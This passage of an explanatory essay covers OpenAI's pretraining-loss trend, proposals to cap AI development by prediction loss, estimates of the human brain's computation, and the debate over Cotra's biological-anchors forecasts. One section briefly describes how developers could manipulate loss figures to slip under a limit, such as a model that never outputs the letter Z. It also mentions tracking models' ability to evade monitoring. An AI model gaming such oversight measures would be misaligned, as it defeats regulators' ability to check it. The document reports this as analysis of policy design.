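Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Every model was tested on the same code, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard passage partly cancels out when models are compared. A small test set would be a bigger problem if newer models had been trained on code that closely resembled it.

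OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If the change reduced the number of tokens in the test code by 5%, the loss per token would rise by about 0.045, even if the model predicted the code as a whole equally well. That rise would offset two years of progress at the pace before 2026.

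Correcting for such a change would raise the early line's slope to roughly 0.036 a year and reduce METR's ratio from seven to a little over four. It wouldn't remove the break, which came almost two years after GPT-4o.

Ord also objected to the use of code, since recent models train with more focus on it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence against this objection. He measured the loss of 19 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which he used. But OpenAI's focus on code may have been unusual, and only tests of its base models on other text could settle the question.

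#### Data that would decide

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. That chart would help most to distinguish the explanations, especially if the figures left out reinforcement learning. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, instead of tokens, would remove the effect of the tokenizer.

| Explanation | Loss against training computation | Loss per character on other kinds of text | Pace after 2026 |
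|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed work | Larger runs explain much of the fall, and methods improve in one step | The break remains | Falls back |
| Help from AI | Loss at equal computation keeps falling faster | The break remains | Stays fast or increases |
| Measurement | Depends on the fault | The break shrinks or disappears | No clear prediction |

Knowing when each pretraining run finished would also help, because it would show whether the improvements really came so close together. OpenAI plotted its models by release or evaluation date, and a base model may exist for months before release.

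### What loss misses

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026 in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 study of scaling laws. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to a limit on development based on loss alone.

His main objection is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of his reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

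| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 equals about one month of progress at the pace before 2026, so OpenAI's move to reasoning models barely appears in the loss curve. oaoage puts the two models 22 points apart, using scores labeled as coming from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Epoch AI itself lists o3 at 147 and three versions of GPT-4o at 128 to 130, a gap of 17 to 19 points, which does not change the argument. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

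Ranking models by loss can put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Among models without reasoning training, lower loss did go with a higher score, with GPT-4.5 beating GPT-4o by 10 points.

Ivanov measured how much progress happens without any change in loss. He used base models' loss and release dates to predict the ECI scores of his 19 models, all of them reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight scores rose 13.3 points a year. Improvements that loss doesn't capture therefore accounted for about half of the total annual gain. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

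#### Comparisons and manipulation

The published losses of OpenAI and Anthropic can't be compared directly, because each company tested its models on its own code. Only the slopes can be compared, and even those depend on how the test code differs. A common test would help, but developers would still need to agree on many details. Magic, an AI company, describes some of them in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, an account of its own training methods. It compared open-weight base models on private code and found that some of the software for running the models had faults that affected the probabilities. It also extracted the text of its test documents with a different program from the one it used for training, because a model can learn to predict a particular program's quirks.

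Kaplan also objects that developers could shift their figures by changing the training mix or the test format. Under a limit, a developer would want its model to look worse at prediction, which is easy to arrange. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter. Its loss is therefore infinite as soon as one appears in the test text. An inspector would notice this manipulation but might miss a subtler one.

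### Why capability scores showed no break

OpenAI's scores rose much more slowly in 2026 than they should have if better prediction makes models more capable. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall of 0.09 on METR's line between February and September 2026 would have added more than 30 points. OpenAI's score rose by only about 13, from 156 for GPT-5.3 Codex to 169 for GPT-6 Astra, including any gains from post-training.

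Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested an explanation on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a task. A model that reasons well over a long answer can score highly even if its base model predicts no better than an older one. The ECI and METR's capability index both let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores combine this skill with the quality of the base model. The balance between the two has changed in OpenAI's models.

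On this account, OpenAI's scores rose in 2024 and 2025 mainly because its models learned to use longer answers, while loss barely changed. In 2026, more of the gain came from better base models and less from improvements in using longer answers. This would fit nostalgebraist's observation that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising faster in 2024 and have not sped up again since.

The explanation requires one source of progress to slow down at about the time the other sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but the timing could also be a coincidence in a small set of models. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Researchers could test it by limiting every model's answers to the same short length. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should show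 a break in early 2026.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. A limit would hold back different kinds of progress depending on which measure it used.

As methods improve, a fixed limit on training operations allows more capable models, whereas a limit on prediction loss accounts for those improvements, at least in pretraining. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this argument in a personal capacity, in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase. Tenobrus was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computation alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

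But models could keep improving under a limit on loss. If Ivanov's result holds more widely, a complete freeze would slow progress by about half, to between 35% and 75% of its former pace. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies would move money and staff into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that such a shift could be more dangerous than continued pretraining. Companies could also spend the waiting period finding better ways to train models, as Lorica notes, so loss might fall sharply once the limit was lifted.

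It is also unclear where to set the limit. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Kaplan proposes instead tracking measures such as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what a limit is supposed to control, but harder to calculate than loss.

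Loss is also harder for outsiders to check than computation, which they can estimate without using the model. Measuring loss requires access to the base model, and the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT aren't openly available. A limit on loss would depend on the companies' own figures unless they let inspectors run the tests.

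## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Training computation, benchmark scores and prediction loss all describe machines. Expressing the brain's work in floating-point operations (FLOP) would give people and machines a common unit, and forecasters have used such figures to predict when AI will match people. Each figure is an estimate of how much computation a computer would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. Nobody can count operations in a brain as on a chip, because neurons exchange electrical and chemical signals instead of performing additions and multiplications.

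In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) asks how many FLOP/s would be enough. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would do the steel bridge's job, but a cleverer design might need fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals".

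Carlsmith judged 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s the most plausible range, and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, has become a common central estimate. A computer running at that speed would perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year.

### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common way to estimate the brain's computation starts with its wiring. When the voltage in a neuron crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre that connects to other neurons at junctions called synapses. Each arriving spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can imitate this by adding the synapse's strength to a running total, which takes one FLOP.

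| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Product (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Several older estimates assumed that neurons spike around 100 times a second, which would multiply the results by 100 to 1,000. Carlsmith thinks this rate is too high because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who estimated an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. At 1.8 spikes a second, neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

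The high value of 100 FLOP per spike allows for details that a single addition misses. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar assigned 40 FLOP to how a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more to learning, which changes the strength of synapses.

The method assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

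But the count could also be far too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying the same method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The V100 actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could go wrong in the same way if the brain uses many unreliable neurons to represent what a computer could store as one number. There is some evidence that it does, since most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten dimensions.

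### How complicated is one neuron?

A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. A simulation may have to repeat this calculation at every time step, whether or not any spikes arrive, so it may add a significant amount of computation even though the brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons. The table uses Carlsmith's figures and rounds the number of neurons to 100 billion.

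| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple function used in artificial neural networks, every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer artificial neural network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

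The last row comes from work by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, published as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2021. They trained artificial networks to predict the voltage and spikes of a detailed simulated cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each predicted them accurately. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. NMDA receptors respond more strongly when the voltage around them is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together can reinforce one another.

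The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond it simulates. That comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. If every neuron needed such a network, simulating the brain would take 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that it does. A more thorough search might find a smaller network, as Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledged. The network also predicts voltage and spike timing perhaps more precisely than the brain's tasks require. More fundamentally, a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer, just as a hurricane may take a supercomputer to forecast but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, which is to teach a living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If that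 worked, it would be strong evidence for the higher figure.

Newer evidence suggests that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes the same kind of test on simulated cells from both species. With 128 units per layer, the artificial networks predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell at every depth tried. The paper attributes this to human neurons' stronger NMDA effects and their larger, more intricate dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The result makes very high estimates somewhat more plausible. But the test measures how accurately a network predicts a cell, so it doesn't show how much of the cell's behaviour a computer would have to reproduce.

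A higher recent estimate for the whole brain depends mostly on the assumption that every neuron fires at its maximum rate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per cycle and by 1,000 to 2,000 cycles a second, which gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That cycle rate is the fastest a neuron could fire, given the short pause it needs after each spike. A living brain doesn't have the energy to fire all its neurons that fast. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same calculation gives 8.6 × 10¹² to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

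### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, measure how much computation they need for it, and scale up to the whole brain. This avoids modelling neurons. In the best-known example, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

About a million fibres carry signals from the retina to the rest of the brain. Moravec treated each one as signalling, about ten times a second, whether a small patch of the image contained an edge or movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take 1 million × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

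Both steps are open to challenge. Researchers have since found that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be and suppresses the blur when the eye jumps from one point to another. The scaling factor also depends on what is compared. Carlsmith found that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses.

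He also tried two newer artificial networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used data from salamanders, and Batty and colleagues (2017) used data from monkeys.

| Basis | Retina | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 10⁹ instructions per second | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
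| Batty and colleagues | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

The newer estimates for the retina are at least 10,000 times Moravec's, partly because predicting each cell's spikes is a different task from finding edges. Carlsmith gives them little weight because nobody had shown that such large networks were necessary, and it was unclear how much more computation they would need to cover a whole retina.

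Carlsmith also compares the brain with an image-recognition program, EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person and uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise roughly ten images a second, so the program would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the brain does comparable work, and how much larger the program would have to be to recognise everything that people can. His guesses give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he calls the inputs "very made-up".

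### Limits from energy and communication

Physics may provide an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *k* × *T* × ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 K, that is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary operation replaces two 8-bit numbers with one, erasing at least 8 bits. A perfectly efficient computer could therefore perform about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations a second on the brain's power.

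This is less than the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s implied by giving every neuron its own seven-layer network. For that figure to be right, neurons would have to compute in a way that erases far fewer bits than ordinary arithmetic does. Such computation is possible in theory, so the limit isn't strict. But Carlsmith reports that most of the experts he asked doubted that the brain comes anywhere near the limit. A single spike in the cortex releases more than 10 billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

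The last method compares how much information moves within brains and computers. AI Impacts, a research group, treated the brain as a network in which each spike crossing a synapse is one step along a connection. It estimated that the brain takes 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ of these steps a second. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each comparable step, and the same ratio in the brain would give 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

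Comparing the brain's communication with that of a V100 chip gives a lower figure. The AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimates that the chip moves data 10 to 300 times as fast as the brain. If computation scales with communication, matching the brain would take no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But storing the strengths of all the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, with a combined speed of 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The answer changes more than a thousandfold depending on whether the computer has to match the brain's communication or its memory. Carlsmith did not check these estimates closely and gives them little weight.

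### How confident is the estimate?

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are the personal judgements of someone who is not a neuroscientist. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warns that they may have leaned towards low figures. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on copying brains into computers, attendees favoured levels of detail that would need 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, but they were not a typical group either.

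Estimates differ partly because some are for simulating a brain's physical workings, which takes far more detail than building a machine that does the same tasks. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for such simulations, from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The figure depends on whether the simulation stops at groups of neurons or includes the chemistry inside them.

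Several later works took 10¹⁵ from Carlsmith, so its popularity is not independent evidence for it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts the number, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from it and raises it by one or two orders of magnitude. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and notes that the question "has no canonical answer". The 10¹⁵ figure is reasonable as a rough midpoint, but Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so a conclusion that depends on the figure being 10¹⁵ rather than 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ has little support.

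### What the figure leaves out

#### Memory

A processor can only work on numbers that the computer can store and fetch in time. One experiment cited by Carlsmith found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, which implies 60 to 600 terabytes for the whole brain. A computer would also have to move this data to its processor, whereas the brain stores and uses information in the same place. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so his program regenerated the network's wiring at every time step.

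#### Sparse activity

Most synapses are idle at any moment. With one spike a second and steps of one millisecond, a synapse is active in one step out of 1,000. Carlsmith counts only the active steps, but ordinary AI chips often carry out a multiplication even when one of the numbers is zero. The chip maker Cerebras has estimated that 50% to 98% of multiplications in neural networks are wasted in this way. So a real machine might need to perform many more operations per second than he counts.

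#### Learning

The figure covers the changes that occur in synapses as a brain runs, but not the computation needed to produce a trained system. Training an artificial network takes far more computation than using it once. ResNet-152, an image classifier, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and takes about 10¹⁰ to label one picture. A machine as fast as the brain would still need to acquire the brain's abilities, and nobody knows how efficiently the brain learns, measured in FLOP.

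#### Inherited structure

A newborn's brain already has some structure. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most about a gigabyte of information, far too little to set the strength of 10¹⁴ synapses individually. It can only provide general rules for how the brain grows and learns. Evolution produced those rules over hundreds of millions of years, and an estimate of the brain's operations per second doesn't include that process.

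Computing speed is not enough without this kind of knowledge, as research on the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows. The worm has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating all of them with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which a laptop can easily do. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

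### Ten bits a second

Counting what a person does instead of what happens inside the brain gives a very different number. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory, and estimated that people handle about 10 bits of information a second in each.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second, given a task and a set of possible actions. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so a fast typist who produces ten characters a second conveys about 10 bits per second. A brain implant with more electrodes wouldn't raise the rate much, because the person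 would still have to decide what to write. Zheng and Meister suggest, half jokingly, that typing through such an implant might eventually be about as fast as a phone call.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain would use 10¹⁴ operations for each bit of behaviour. The low rate of output doesn't show that the brain computes little, because a short answer can require a great deal of work. Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes took about 900 years of processor time, spread over many machines, although together they are only about 800 bits long.

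How people compare with machines also depends on the measure. By the central estimate, a brain performs about as many operations per second as one H100 chip. But a language model that writes 50 tokens a second, at two bits per token, outputs 100 bits a second, ten times as many as a person.

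## Can brain-based estimates date the arrival of human-level AI?

Forecasters can compare the brain with AI training by multiplying the brain's speed by a length of time. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the common central estimate, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. GPT-6 Astra's training took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 940 times as much. Even if brains run at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the training took more than nine times what a brain performs in that period. If human-level AI required only as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime, developers would probably have built it years ago.

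In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Carlsmith's study, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when a developer could afford it. A biological anchor is an estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI that starts from a biological quantity, such as the brain's activity over a lifetime. The report counts a model as transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model need not be human-level, since it could transform the economy while lacking some human abilities. When she released the draft, Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

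### From computation to a date

The method compares the computation that a transformative model would require with the computation that a developer could afford.

1. Estimate the training computation a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020.
2. Reduce that amount each year as algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that it halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until it has fallen by a factor of between 100 and 100,000.
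3. Estimate the largest affordable training run each year. She assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the required amount.

The first step assigns a probability to each possible amount of computation, so the method gives a probability for every year. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the report gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

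### Six anchors

| Anchor | Starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's speed and the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
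| Long horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback within 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra started from 10²⁴ FLOP and multiplied by 1,000, mainly because AI models learn from far more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. Babies may also inherit expectations about faces, language and physical objects that a network has to learn. She then gave less weight to amounts of computation developers could already afford, which raised the median to 10²⁸. She still doubted this anchor because, if so little computation were enough, a rich company would probably have paid for it already.

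The three horizon anchors start from the brain's speed instead of its total activity. They share a formula:

training computation = F × H × N

- *F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. The central value is 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's speed, because Cotra expected artificial designs to be less efficient.
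- *H* is the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.
- *N* is the number of separate training examples, which rises with the number of parameters. The central estimate for parameters is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

At a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of the short range, the median of 10³¹ FLOP implies about 3 × 10¹³ examples.

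A model that answers customer-service calls gets feedback within minutes, but one that has to master a complex skill over months, as people do, might need far longer before anyone could tell whether it had improved. Cotra called this delay, the horizon, her biggest source of uncertainty. In one illustration, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next-longest tasks, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the computation needed for training by more than 100,000.

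The genome anchor also assumes a brain-like speed and a horizon of years, but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Evolution produced large brains by selecting among compact genomes, so researchers might be able to search among compact programs in a similar way. Cotra was sceptical because each parameter would have to control millions of operations at a time, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. The mouse genome is also about the same size as the human genome. She calculated that if the idea worked, researchers could already have trained a small model to learn new video games quickly, at a cost of a few million dollars, but nobody had done so.

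For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ tiny animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons first appeared. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a difference that equals only about a year of growth if training computation grows fivefold annually. A bigger problem is that the calculation covers only nervous systems. A computer that reran evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings, which might take many orders of magnitude more computation.

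The weights are personal judgements. The weighted average of the six exponents is about 35, so the combined estimate is close to the medium-horizon anchor. David Roodman, who reviewed an early draft, mainly criticised its "ecumenical" approach of taking a weighted average of rival hypotheses (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). If one of the anchors is right, the average of all six is probably wrong.

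### How far the date moves

If the record for training computation grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches an anchor *A* after log(*A* ÷ *C*) ÷ log *g* years, where *C* is the current record of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the evolution anchor at fivefold growth, that is 14.0 ÷ 0.70, or about 20 years. The table gives years from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Anchor | Operations grow 5× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.5× a year | Operations grow 4× and efficiency 3× a year |
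|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.8 | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 5.8 | 10 | 23 | 1.0 |
| Genome | 9.3 | 16 | 37 | 3.3 |
| Medium horizon | 11 | 19 | 43 | 4.2 |
| Long horizon | 16 | 28 | 63 | 7.5 |
| Evolution | 20 | 35 | 80 | 10 |

The first three columns don't account for better training methods. The last column does, which Cotra's approach requires because her anchors assume the methods of 2020. If efficiency has tripled every year since mid-2020, matching GPT-6 Astra with those methods would have taken about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That leaves a smaller gap to each anchor, and the gap closes faster as methods keep improving.

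The assumed growth rate changes the date about as much as the choice of anchor does. For the medium-horizon anchor, the dates run from late 2030 to 2069, depending on the growth rate. The 20-year figure for evolution isn't a realistic forecast because it assumes fivefold growth throughout, and the supply of chips and money probably won't allow that for much more than two more years.

Uncertainty about the brain adds to this. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computation covers four orders of magnitude, which shifts the lifetime anchor's date by nearly six years if training computation grows fivefold a year. For the horizon anchors, a faster brain implies a larger model, which also needs more training examples. Cotra estimates that a tenfold change in the model's speed therefore changes its training computation about a hundredfold, so the same range shifts the date by about 11 years.

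### Do brains and AI use computation in comparable ways?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that better numbers couldn't make this kind of forecast reliable. He began with Moravec, who in 1988 used the retina to estimate the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations a second and predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

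According to Yudkowsky, the date human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot the first but knew almost nothing about the other two. Cotra added the computation needed for training, which Moravec had left out. Yudkowsky thought she had only replaced one irrelevant biological quantity with another, and that giving it a wide probability distribution didn't help.

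Yudkowsky's main analogy is with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either uses it.

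Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that computation has been a much better guide to AI progress than energy has. AI had improved steadily as researchers used more computation, and it had started to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition as its computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. One reader commented on Yudkowsky's post that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so forecasters should give computation the most weight.

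Karnofsky is right that computation is a more informative measure than watts, and scaling laws support him. But those laws relate one AI model's computation to another's. They don't show that a network matches a person once its computation reaches some multiple of the brain's, so Yudkowsky's objection holds against any claim that a particular anchor marks the threshold for human-level AI.

#### New methods

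Yudkowsky also expected biological estimates to be too high. Around 2006, someone told him that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations and that AI was therefore far away. He dismissed the number because he was sure researchers would find a method that needed less computation than rerunning evolution. Gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of parameters that developers use to train AI today, turned out to need much less. He argued that researchers would probably find an even more efficient method over the next three decades.

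Cotra's model does allow for better methods, but it treats them as a steady fall in the computation needed. Yudkowsky argued that if methods had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, a developer with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation should be able to reproduce the AI of 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because adding more layers to the networks of 2006 mostly didn't work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer helps most in large training runs, which partly supports him, since no single multiplier can describe a gain that varies with the size of the run.

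#### The thirty-year pattern

Yudkowsky's weakest objection is that the report's median fits Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years in the future. A suspicious date doesn't identify an error in the model. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the pattern only loosely, and that his own median was 40 years away. He also thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive for its time, when most people assumed that such AI was nowhere close.

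But the joke does point to a real weakness in the model, its many adjustable inputs. Marius Hobbhahn used his own best guesses for them in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and got a median of 2036. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, remembers getting about 2030. A critic told him that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, the choice of inputs must follow from intuition. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central role.

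### A bound or a best guess?

Karnofsky mainly defended biological anchors as a way to bound the arrival date of transformative AI, not pinpoint it. On this reading, Cotra's report describes one very expensive way to build transformative AI and estimates when a developer could afford it, by which time someone will have used that method or found a cheaper one. Cotra makes this argument in the report, so Karnofsky thought most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions she had not made.

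Yudkowsky answered that the bound fails if the compute-intensive method doesn't work. He suspected that a model like GPT-3, scaled up to the size Cotra calculated, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. That guess looks wrong, because developers have improved language models far beyond GPT-4. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for almost three years, but it fell quickly in 2026.

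Yudkowsky called the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late. In his dialogue, a character representing Open Philanthropy objects that an estimate known to be too late does provide information. Yudkowsky admits "some justice" in the objection but separates the two claims, saying that the biological calculation told him little and that his own understanding of AI suggested earlier dates.

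The bounding argument is the best defence of the report, but it has two limitations. First, the method bounds when a developer could afford the training run, while data, testing, regulation or a deliberate slowdown could delay the model itself. Second, Cotra used her probabilities as a central estimate, not just a bound, because she thought these delays and the chance of a cheaper method roughly offset each other. Yudkowsky's criticism applies much more strongly to a central estimate than to an upper bound, which can be useful even when it is decades too late.

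### The record so far

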